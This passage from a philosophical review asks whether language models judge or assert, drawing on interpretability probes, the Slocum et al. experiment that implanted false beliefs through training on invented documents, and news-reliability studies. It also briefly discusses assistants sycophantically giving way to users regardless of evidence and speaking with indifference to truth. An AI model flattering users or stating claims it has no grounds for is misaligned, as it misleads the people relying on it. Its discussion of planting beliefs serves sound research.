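In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's answer better than it predicted the truth. The axis could still be a form of assent, because assent should match a model's judgment even when that judgment is wrong. But it would predict the answer equally well if it were only a plan to write the word "right". In the exception, Qwen2.5 72B, the axis separated true claims from false ones almost perfectly, although the model answered more than a fifth of the questions wrongly. The axis in that model therefore can't simply be a copy of the coming answer, but this result comes from only one model and 100 easy questions.

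A better test would reverse the question. In the factual tasks, accepting the statement always meant giving the positive answer, "right" or "yes". If the model were asked whether it is *wrong* that "a" comes before "b", accepting that order would mean answering "no". An axis of assent to the statement should then favor "no", while an axis for positive answers should favor "yes". Until someone runs this test, the positive-answer explanation seems at least as good as the researchers' own, especially since the axis came from questions about support and opposition and strongly affects the choice between pleasant and unpleasant words.

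Even if the axis does encode assent, it may play no part in most of what an assistant writes. Lu and colleagues expect it to have little influence when the model doesn't have to take a position, as when someone asks for the sum of 3 and 8. They also studied only assistants, so their results don't show whether base models have such an axis.

### Recognising a name

Another internal signal affects whether a model makes a statement at all. Researchers found it with sparse autoencoders, which, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, break a model's activations into many simpler patterns, called features, without labeled examples. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features were active for films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could state facts about, and others for those it could not. Strengthening an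 unknown-entity feature made the assistant decline questions about familiar names, and strengthening a known-entity feature made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have used a distinction that next-token training had already produced.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default when someone asks it a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates known-answer features, which suppress the default features so that the model answers. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the default features stay active. When the researchers activated the known-answer features anyway, the model made up a sport for him.

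This mechanism clearly meets the condition of use, but it tracks familiarity with a subject, not the truth of a statement about it. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the same model named a famous paper that he did not write, probably because it recognised his name. Declining to answer is therefore some evidence that a model distinguishes subjects it can speak about from those it can't, but answering is weak evidence that it has judged its answer to be true.

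### Facts implanted by training

A more direct way to study what it takes for a model to accept a claim is to make it accept a new one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in the assistant model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a wrong account of a recent news event, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). They compared three methods: telling the model the claim in its instructions, editing the connections that seemed to store the relevant fact, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

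They measured what they call belief depth in three ways. A deep belief should affect the model's work on related tasks, survive challenges, and resemble genuine knowledge when measured with probes. One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how far it spread, they asked the model, without mentioning the claim, to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether the answers fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

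Instructions and invented documents both changed the answers to such indirect questions, while editing mostly failed. The researchers also challenged the models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. The model that had only received instructions often gave up the claim, while the one trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Under probing, claims from instructions also looked different from genuine knowledge, while claims from documents often looked similar to it.

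The contrast between instructions and documents comes about as close as any experiment has to the difference between supposing and judging. A model given instructions behaves like someone who plays along with a false claim and drops it when pressed, whereas a model trained on the documents behaves like someone who has been misinformed. The researchers trained on the documents by ordinary next-token prediction, which counts against the sceptic's claim that such training can't supply a stance. This evidence isn't decisive, because they started with an assistant, and its earlier post-training may be why it gave the documents' contents as answers.

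Two other findings make the stance look less like a judgment. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as an error when asked what was wrong with a text. A person might be inconsistent in this way, though seldom so quickly. The second finding is the resistance to argument, which Slocum and colleagues treat as a sign of depth. A stance that is sensitive to truth should change in response to good evidence. The resistance may still have been reasonable, since thousands of documents supported the claim and only one opponent denied it. The less plausible claims were also the easiest to dislodge, which suggests that the model's other knowledge could partly correct them.

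### Confidence and guessing

Judgments usually come with some degree of confidence, and there is a standard way to find out what a person's is. We ask them to announce a number x between 0 and 1, and pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement turns out to be true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real confidence is p, they can expect to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

which is largest when x equals p, so it pays to be honest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it.

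According to Millière and Buckner's summary, Keeling and Street (2025) argue that the three usual substitutes are unreliable too. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is, but the software generates that reply partly at random, like any other text. Another is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The result then depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random but shouldn't affect how sure the model is. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, it will print "Canberra" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.5 and 60% at 2.

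The remaining method is to read confidence directly from the token probabilities. Keeling and Street object that these are probabilities of strings of words, not degrees of confidence in the claims those words express. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "The" 0.3, "It" 0.15 and "Sydney" 0.05. The 0.5 understates its tendency to name Canberra, because most answers that start with "The" or "It" will also name Canberra. We could add up the probabilities of all the replies that give the same answer, if we had a rule for identifying them. But even this total would measure only how often the model says that Canberra is the capital, not how strongly its internal states favour that answer. These objections show that confidence can't be read off a model's output in any simple way. The model may still have confidence, and if so, a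 probe could in principle find it.

A model's probabilities can carry information about whether a sentence is grammatical without amounting to a verdict. Base models generally give grammatical sentences higher probabilities than similar ungrammatical ones, so researchers can use the probabilities to tell them apart. But Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that base models seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, they also struggled to produce ungrammatical sentences on request. The ability to separate grammar from meaning explicitly seems to appear after a little further training, even on a few examples that include no judgments about grammar.

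This could mean that base models have a verdict and lack only the habit of answering questions. Or they may have only a tendency to write good sentences, from which post-training builds a verdict. The small amount of training favours the first explanation, since it is hard to see how examples on other subjects could teach grammatical judgment from nothing. But five-year-olds speak well without being able to say what makes a sentence ungrammatical, as Lupyan points out, so a speaker can follow a rule without making any judgment about it. Similarly, a base model may reliably continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" without having any separate state of accepting that this is so.

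Current assistants vary widely in how often they answer without knowing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. Some leading models give wrong answers to most of these questions, while others decline most of them.

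The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which differs from the chance that a given answer is wrong. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and 59 wrong, and declines 41, has a rate of 59%. Another that gets 400 right and 66 wrong, and declines 534, has a rate of 11%, although it has made more mistakes. The rate does show that some developers have produced models that usually decline when they lack the answer, despite the incentive to guess that most tests create. It can't show how many of the wrong answers were guesses. A model that had learned something false from its training text would state it and be marked wrong, just like a model that had picked a name at random. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to look at each model's activations before it answered.

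## Whether judging requires commitment and responsibility

Even if a probe could show that a model represents a statement as true before writing it, some philosophers would deny that the model had judged anything. They hold that a judgment also requires a thinker who is in some way committed to it or responsible for it, though they disagree about what that involves.

We can test their accounts on a short exchange, similar to an example in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* about the starting time of a film. A driver asks an assistant whether the bridge is open, and it replies that it is. The driver, who has just reached the barrier, writes back that the bridge is closed. The assistant apologises, agrees that the bridge is closed, and promises to be more careful. If a person had sent these replies, we would say they had judged the bridge to be open and then changed their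 mind.

### Answering for a claim

The American philosopher Robert Brandom treats judging and asserting as ways of taking on a commitment. Someone who claims that a bridge is closed is also committed to what follows from the claim, for example that nobody can drive across, and must give a reason if challenged. Brandom calls it scorekeeping when other people keep track of what each speaker is committed to and whether the speaker has good enough reasons. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, but it isn't claiming that anything is red, because it can't draw conclusions from the squawk or give reasons for it.

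The assistant does better than the parrot. If the driver asks whether the airport bus can still use the bridge, the assistant will probably say no and mention the barrier. But a person who gives up a claim should also give up whatever depended on it. As Graves explains Brandom's view, judging obliges a person to "weed out materially incompatible commitments", and doing so is part of what makes someone a single subject with many views. If the assistant had earlier estimated a journey of 20 minutes, assuming that the bridge was open, it should now withdraw that estimate too.

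Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried something similar with one answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad pressed the model to use more moral vocabulary, then told it to assume a research finding that conflicted with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". We can learn little about assistants in general from a single answer. A larger experiment wouldn't settle the matter for Brandom either, because people also overlook the consequences of changing their minds. We can criticise them for it because they had an obligation to notice, and the dispute is over whether a model has that obligation.

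*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models supply possible moves in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, while people decide what standing those moves have. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) applies Brandom's theory more favourably to models, treating training on human feedback as a source of norms for them. But the practice Brandom describes is reciprocal, and in that training people assess the model while the model doesn't assess them. Assistants can challenge their users. The driver's assistant could have asked whether this was the right bridge, but the driver would hardly feel obliged to give it a reason. If people came to feel such an obligation, Brandom's theory might give a different answer about models, because on his view people create commitments by holding one another to them.

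### The "I" in "I was wrong"

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that knowing an object takes both concepts and what he called intuition, which in humans is the presentation of a particular thing through the senses. The concept of a bridge applies to many bridges, and seeing one gives the thinker something to apply it to. A judgment unites such elements in a single consciousness, so that the thinker could add "I think" to all of them. Brandom reads the "I think" as marking who is responsible for the judgment, and adds that a judgment is the smallest thing a thinker can be responsible for. A thinker can be right or wrong in judging that "the bridge is closed", but the concept "bridge" alone gives them nothing to be right or wrong about.

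The assistant in our exchange lacks the sensory part because it only read about the barrier that the driver saw. It is also unclear what its "I" stands for. Software can pass a conversation to a different model halfway through, and the new model could then apologise for an answer it had not produced. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a conversation that began with a user complaining to Microsoft Copilot that an answer it had given "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been, so it accepted the blame without knowing what the mistake was.

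Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots have no first-person beliefs, and that copying first-person language can't supply them. When you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. This is a good reason to give little weight to the words "I was wrong", but it doesn't show that a model couldn't come to have a first-person belief in some other way. The assistant might also give up the claim that the bridge is open without having any view about itself. A Kantian would object that a thought to which nobody could add "I think" would not be anyone's judgment.

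In *Fellow Cognizants?*, Ranaee (2025) concludes that a strict Kantian should be agnostic about whether language models have cognition, because we have no access to any experience they may have or to how they process language internally. Probes and steering now give researchers some access to the processing, so the lack of access to experience is the better reason for agnosticism. Ranaee also suggests that models could count as having cognition if we read Kant's most basic concepts, such as cause and substance, as concepts about language.

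### Enough evidence to say yes

In *Insight* (1957), the Canadian philosopher and Jesuit priest Bernard Lonergan distinguished understanding, which produces a possible answer, from judging, which settles the question "Is it so?" He held that a thinker can reasonably say yes only after grasping that the conditions for the answer to be true are met, and that saying yes any earlier is a guess. For example, a bridge is closed if a barrier is blocking the only road onto it. A driver can reasonably judge that the bridge is closed after seeing the barrier, provided no relevant doubt remains, such as whether the barrier belongs to another road.

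Church Life Journal's *The Application of Bernard Lonergan's Cognitional Structure in Ethical AI* holds that AI lacks people's innate orientation towards truth. Lonergan's account suggests a way to test part of this claim. If the assistant's first answer was only the most likely reply, it was a guess. Its retraction might be better founded, since a driver at a barrier is a good witness, but only if the driver's evidence caused the assistant to retract.

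To find out, researchers could vary the correction. In one version the driver reports seeing the barrier, in another the driver only has a feeling that the bridge is closed, and in a third the assistant has just read an official notice that it is open. An assistant that gives way equally often in all three is responding to disagreement, not evidence. Ying and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy could not separate a response to disagreement from a response to evidence, because the user claimed to be an expert. Even an assistant that passed this test might not satisfy Lonergan, who considered grasping the evidence a conscious act.

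### Caring whether one is right

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts judgment with "reckoning", the calculation and pattern recognition that computers do well. For Smith, a system that judges has to distinguish the world from its own representations of it, and care whether they match. He drew on the philosopher John Haugeland, whose complaint that computers "don't give a damn" appears in Almotahari (2025), *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. If the assistant only reckons, it replaced one sentence about the bridge with another without caring which was true.

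This condition may seem too strong, because a bored clerk in a traffic office can judge that the bridge is closed without caring whether that is right. Smith could reply that the clerk does care about the truth in other cases, such as whether the last train home is running, and that a thinker must care about the truth but need not do so in every judgment. Whether a language model could meet this condition then depends on what caring is. If it is a tendency to check doubtful claims and correct mistakes, a model could have it to some degree, and developers could strengthen it. If it is a feeling, Smith needs a further argument that a thinker without feelings could not take anything to be true.

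Cooperative speakers consider what their conversation partner wants to find out and act accordingly, a form of care for the listener that Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a shared project, anyone who benefits from this respect without returning it is free riding, so we owe it to whoever shows it to us. Almotahari argues that we don't owe it to present-day language models, and concludes that they don't have it and so can't make assertions. But anyone who suspects that assistants do have this respect will also doubt the premise that we owe them none.

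### Function and sanction

Frege's distinction between judging and asserting allows either without the other, so whether the assistant asserted that the bridge was open is a separate question from whether it judged that it was. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it when it breaks the norms of assertion.

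A base model fails the first requirement, because its outputs are only supposed to be probable continuations. An assistant may meet it if developers have tuned the model to be correct or to stick to its sources. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that Butlin and Viebahn divide the requirement about sanctions into three conditions. The table applies these conditions and descriptive function to the two kinds of model, an adult speaker, and a thermometer that Butlin and Viebahn imagine. Users press a button when the thermometer is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself.

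| Condition | Base model | Assistant | Thermometer | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its outputs are supposed to be true or informative | No | Yes, if tuned for this | Yes | Yes |
| Others can keep track of its credibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is sensitive to their assessments | No | Possibly, through training on feedback | Yes | Yes |
| Losing credibility is bad for it | No | No | No | Yes |

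After the exchange, the driver may stop trusting the assistant and give it a bad rating, which the developers may use in training. Butlin and Viebahn say that none of this is bad for the assistant, because it has no interests. They think it would probably have to be conscious, or care about some feature of itself or its surroundings, to have interests.

The condition about interests explains why the thermometer isn't asserting anything, but it may exclude too much. Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility isn't bad for a young child in any robust sense either, and a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day seems at least close to asserting something. The condition also has little bearing on judgment. Someone alone on an island can judge that the tide is coming in, with nobody there to sanction her. Only a philosopher who explains judgment through the public practice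 of assertion, as Brandom does, can treat a failure to meet Butlin and Viebahn's requirements as evidence that a model doesn't judge.

### Whether somebody else is responsible

Perhaps the company that runs the assistant makes the assertion. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to the philosopher Philip Nickel, who compares machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She asks for the flour, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne object that most chatbot conversations have nobody in the father's position. For example, no one at the company decided to tell the driver that the bridge was open.

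Löhr argues that this leaves a gap in responsibility. A company is responsible for selling a defective product, but a product designed to learn can make mistakes without being defective. Then nobody owes the driver an explanation, although we can hardly make sense of the conversation without supposing that somebody does. Löhr thinks we must either extend our notion of responsibility to some chatbots or conclude that they don't really speak, and prefers to extend it.

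But a newspaper takes responsibility for a wrong timetable even if no editor checked that line, and a company could do the same for its assistant's statements. The driver would then have someone to complain to, but this would not show that anyone at the company had judged the bridge to be open, so it would not answer the sceptic's argument about judgment.

The assistant might have genuinely retracted its answer and still have made an empty promise to be more careful. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies to AI agents the principle that a promise is defective if the speaker can't carry it out. If the assistant keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, the driver's correction can't make it more careful tomorrow. If it has a memory, it can keep the promise only if it stores the correction there.

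### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters", whose statements have only some of the features of full assertion or have them only to a limited degree. They observe that chatbots switch between stating, asking and pretending, and can defend or withdraw a statement. They take the main objections seriously, but argue that each shows only that chatbots partly lack something full assertion requires. For example, a model trained on text may partly understand "red", as a blind person can, and may have states that are somewhat like beliefs.

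Williams and Bayne compare language models to children. A toddler who says "dino!" at a picture may have a confused idea of dinosaurs but can learn from being told that the animal is a rhinoceros. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that assertion does not come in degrees. Williams and Bayne answer that an infant taking a few hesitant steps isn't clearly a walker or a non-walker, and that speaking develops just as gradually. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili gives another reason for mixed verdicts: philosophers have several conceptions of assertion, and machines satisfy them to different degrees.

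The intermediate position is plausible for assertion, which is a social practice with many parts. It fits our exchange, since the assistant withdrew its answer when corrected but had nothing to lose by being wrong. The position is less helpful about judgment, because we can know that the assistant has some features of an asserter without knowing whether it ever judged the bridge to be open.

### Pretence and role-play

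Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' outputs have no literal meaning, because the systems lack the intentions, conventions and causal links that theories of meaning require. Users treat the chatbot as a fictional character who speaks, and this pretence can teach them about the real world. Similarly, if someone tells you that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where a real town is. On this view, only a fictional character retracted anything in our exchange, but the driver could still have learned something true about the bridge.

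Mallory's starting point is doubtful if words can inherit their meaning without a new intention, as Koch and Pepp argue. Williams and Bayne also object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. Magnus and colleagues argue that pretence works less well for apologies. Pretending that the assistant told you about the bridge helps you plan your route, but you usually learn nothing about the world by pretending that it is sorry.

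The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model plays characters, such as the helpful assistant. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the model is supposed to think of an object and answer questions about it. If the model generates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. It had not settled on an object at the start, although the character it was playing claimed to have one in mind.

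The same method would work on the bridge. If the assistant answered "open" in half of the repeated runs and "closed" in the rest, it probably had no settled view to retract. A consistent answer would be harder to explain as performance. An actor playing a traffic reporter can recite a script without believing it, but one who has to improvise accurate reports all day must find out which roads are open. Whatever plays a reliable character may therefore have to make judgments itself. Slocum and colleagues' experiments also count against treating everything a model states as part of a role. The model kept asserting false claims it had learned from documents, even under challenges that usually made it drop claims from its instructions.

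### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech that is indifferent to truth, unlike lying, which requires attention to the truth to hide it. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that this describes ChatGPT's output better than "hallucination" does. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, so their case doesn't depend on its having intentions.

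*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human feedback rewards politeness to people and indifference to truth. Its example is a model that says a meeting is at 3 pm without access to a calendar. The answer is faulty because the model has no justification for it, and it would be no better if the meeting happened to be at 3. People seem to judge one another's assertions similarly. Kneer and Marsili's review of experiments, *The truth about assertion and retraction*, found no general expectation that speakers make only true assertions. We would not blame a person who said the bridge was open after checking an official notice that turned out to be out of date.

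On the bullshit view, the assistant was indifferent to the truth both when it made the mistake and when it corrected itself. It first gave a plausible answer, then gave the driver the agreement that usually follows a complaint. This fairly describes a model that retracts true answers as readily as false ones. It fits less well if developers have trained the model to be correct, or if the model declines to answer about names it doesn't recognise, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Frankfurt's charge could therefore be right about only some assistants.

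### Starting from the fact that models answer

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reverse the usual order of argument. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers us when we ask for the capital of France, and infer other mental capacities from them. Answering a question implies knowing something, which implies believing it. Answering is also an action, which implies an intention. They conclude that such models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents. In our exchange, they would say that the assistant believed the bridge was open and then changed its mind, in the full sense of those words.

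This approach challenges the claim that models lack something judgment requires. If changing one's mind requires caring about the truth, and the assistant changed its mind, then it cares about the truth. Cappelen and Dever also reject two common arguments against models. One is essentially the redescription fallacy, which they compare to arguing that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player. The other treats poor performance as a sign of having no mind, but children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have minds.

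Both replies are sound, but the positive argument depends on what "answer" means. In a weak sense, a calculator answers when we enter 7 × 8, but that doesn't imply that it believes anything. In a stronger sense, answering does imply belief, but a sceptic will not agree that we can simply observe a model answering in this sense. Cappelen and Dever deny that we are speaking loosely or pretending when we say that ChatGPT understands a question. They could add that we don't check for beliefs before saying that a stranger has answered us.

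With a stranger, though, we already know a lot about how people respond to evidence. If we learned that the assistant would have agreed just as readily with a driver who was looking at the wrong bridge, we would stop saying that it had changed its mind. People sometimes agree that way too, and we then say that they gave in rather than that they changed their minds.

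## Experiments comparing how models and people reach the same verdicts

We assume that other people reach their verdicts much as we do, but this may not be true of language models. Suppose a librarian and a model both classify a news site as unreliable. The librarian checked three stories and found that two were invented, while the model responded to the capital letters in the headlines. The model would also classify an accurate site as unreliable if its headlines were in capitals. If models only imitate judgment, experiments might reveal differences of this kind.

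### What matching verdicts can't show

Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, argues that agreement with human raters makes a model reliable as a measuring instrument but doesn't show that it measures the right thing. One of Pita's examples is an experiment by McCoy and colleagues on models trained to detect whether one sentence entails another. A model can often get the right answer by answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words, so the researchers wrote items on which this shortcut fails. The models got fewer than 10% of these items right, compared with 97% for expert annotators and the 50% expected from guessing. A test can show what a verdict is based on only if it separates the evidence from the cues that usually come with it.

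People can take the same shortcut as a model. In another study that Pita describes, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and estimated how attracted the daters were. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the pair exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts such words weakly predicted attraction. Comparing models with people therefore also requires a standard of correctness that doesn't come from either group.

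Sampling can also distort these comparisons, because fifty answers from one model are more like one person answering fifty times than fifty people answering once. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives an example from a classic type of experiment in which people overestimate the share of others who agree with them. The models in the study underestimated that share by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points, because the "others" were samples of the same model and nearly always agreed. A model may also remember the answers if it read about the test items in its training text.

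### Six models rate the news

The best-known comparison is *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It tested GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model read text from the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and classified each outlet as reliable or unreliable, with no definition of either word. It also gave the outlet's political leaning and keywords to explain its verdict. The researchers compared the verdicts mainly with those of NewsGuard, whose staff rate news sites by fixed criteria such as correction policies and openness about ownership. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

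The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. A model can catch more unreliable outlets just by rejecting more outlets overall. One that caught 97% of the unreliable outlets but rejected 35% of the reliable ones would be right about 80% of the time. The researchers also compared the models' verdicts on 916 of the outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The models were often more than 90% accurate on outlets with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable.

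Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than those in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues suggest that this reflects patterns in the training text rather than partisan preferences. Extremist language and misinformation may often occur together there, so that models come to rate legitimate outlets as unreliable if they share some of the vocabulary. The keywords that models picked out fit this explanation. On the homepages of unreliable outlets they often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", while keywords that only summarised the pages were similar for reliable and unreliable outlets.

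In another test, the researchers gave models only an outlet's web address. They scored the verdicts by F1, which is 1 when a classifier finds every target case and flags nothing else. Gemini's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the agreement with NewsGuard is therefore not evidence that the models evaluated a page's content. But a person who knows a newspaper's reputation can also judge it reliable without reading it.

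### The same task for people and a model

Loru and colleagues gave 50 people and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash the same task, to compare their procedures as well as their verdicts. The people and the system each chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, rated the outlet from 1 to 5 on each chosen criterion, and decided whether it was reliable. The people were Italian speakers with no training in assessing sources, and each rated six Italian outlets. The system divided the work among several copies of the model, with one copy rating each criterion and another giving the final verdict. The comparison covers the 27 outlets whose pages the system could download.

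Gemini and people both put factual accuracy first. Gemini usually also ranked openness about ownership among its top three criteria, while people rarely did and often put it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. People's verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's. Gemini identified every unreliable outlet but was less accurate on the reliable ones, and it rejected 77% of the outlets that people had called reliable.

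Loru and colleagues conclude that models may rely on word associations and statistical regularities instead of reasoning about the content. They call the resulting danger "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. But the experiment gives little support for the contrast they draw between models and people. People and Gemini both ranked accuracy first, yet the researchers took this to reflect deliberate reasoning about content in people and word associations in Gemini. The same ranking can't support both readings, and nothing else in the experiment shows how people or models assessed accuracy.

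Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, drew the contrast more sharply in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, a May 2026 article in Scientific American. He writes that people considered external facts, earlier events and their own experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. The PNAS paper instead reports that people favoured tone and style. According to its methods section, people gave ratings and yes-or-no answers, whereas Gemini also wrote explanations, so the two sets of justifications would be hard to compare.

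### Seven fault lines

Two months after the PNAS paper, Quattrociocchi and colleagues went further, concluding that a model's judgment is "simply the next-token distribution" given the text so far. They divide human judgment into seven stages and describe a "fault line" at each, where models work differently from people. The table compares these differences with what the news experiment tested.

| Fault line | People | Models, according to the paper | Evidence from the news experiment |
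|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text | None |
| Parsing | Take in situations | Cut text into tokens | None |
| Experience | Use memories and learned concepts | Use associations between words | Models rated outlets from addresses alone, but people had no such test |
| Motivation | Have goals and emotions | Have none | None |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Follow correlations | The political errors suggest a misleading correlation |
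| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold a verdict | Must always answer | None, since both had to choose yes or no |
| Value | Care about the consequences | Have nothing at stake | None |

The paper cites other experiments for some of these contrasts, including one in which models did much worse on unfamiliar causal relationships. But its general conclusion rests on a description of how models are built and trained, and inferring what a model can't do from that description is the redescription fallacy. The PNAS results are compatible with the conclusion but don't favour it, because a model that had formed real beliefs about news outlets, partly from biased text, could have produced all of them. Such a model would agree with experts on clear cases, recognise many outlets by name and unfairly distrust some right-leaning ones.

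The claim about metacognition also looks too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models can't recognise when they don't know something, but Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal features that make it decline questions about unfamiliar names.

The meaning of "epistemia" has shifted too. The PNAS paper calls it an illusion, the December paper calls it a structural condition, not a psychological quirk, and the *Scientific American* article calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. As a warning to users against accepting fluent answers without checking them, the idea holds whether or not models judge. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts that the danger is real, but instead of contrasting a person who knows with a machine that doesn't, it focuses on the separation of generated text from the practices by which people interpret and verify claims. That seems a better use of the idea, because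 it doesn't assume an answer to whether models judge.

### Surface cues and different routes

Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, objects that Loru and colleagues treat success as a deficiency, because they describe the models' verdicts as an illusion even though the models matched the experts and people did not. Gilestro compares this to the treatment of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who published a book of poems in 1773 after eighteen prominent Bostonians had examined her and confirmed that she wrote them. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed her work as imitation. Gilestro stresses that the moral situations are not comparable, but argues that both dismissals make the mistake of defining real intelligence so that no performance could count as evidence of it.

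The objection to Loru and colleagues' contrast is fair, since their participants relied on surface cues. But Gilestro overstates the models' advantage. The figures of 85% to 97% come from English outlets that the participants never saw. Gemini called most of the Italian outlets unreliable, and a rater who called every outlet unreliable would also have caught all the bad ones.

Different methods can give equally good grounds for the same verdict. A sommelier may identify a wine by tasting it, and a chemist by measuring its acids. Professional fact-checkers check who owns a news site, so on this point Gemini's ranking was closer to expert practice than the participants' was. But a ranking shows only what a rater says is important, which may not be what caused the verdict. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that current assistants and people also differ in how they anchor the meaning of abstract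 concepts, but it can't cleanly separate the effects of next-token training from those of post-training. Neither difference shows that a model's verdict is an imitation, which would require the model to give the same verdict whether or not it was true.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Another way to look for imitation is to test whether a model can use a concept that it explains well. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why exams work for people. Human misunderstandings are regular enough for a few good questions to expose them. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define the form wrongly and make the same mistake in every poem.

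They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which gives 1 for each example that counts as an instance and 0 for each that doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S that no person could answer correctly without having the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

The model passes a test that would be enough to show that a person understands the concept, but it still has the concept wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were said to be façades with nothing behind them.

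The researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Of these definitions, 94.2% were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to identify whether examples fit the concept, produce its own example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then answered correctly that the word didn't rhyme.

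The reported potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is twice the actual error rate, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 27% of examples and failed 40% of the time on each of the other two tasks.

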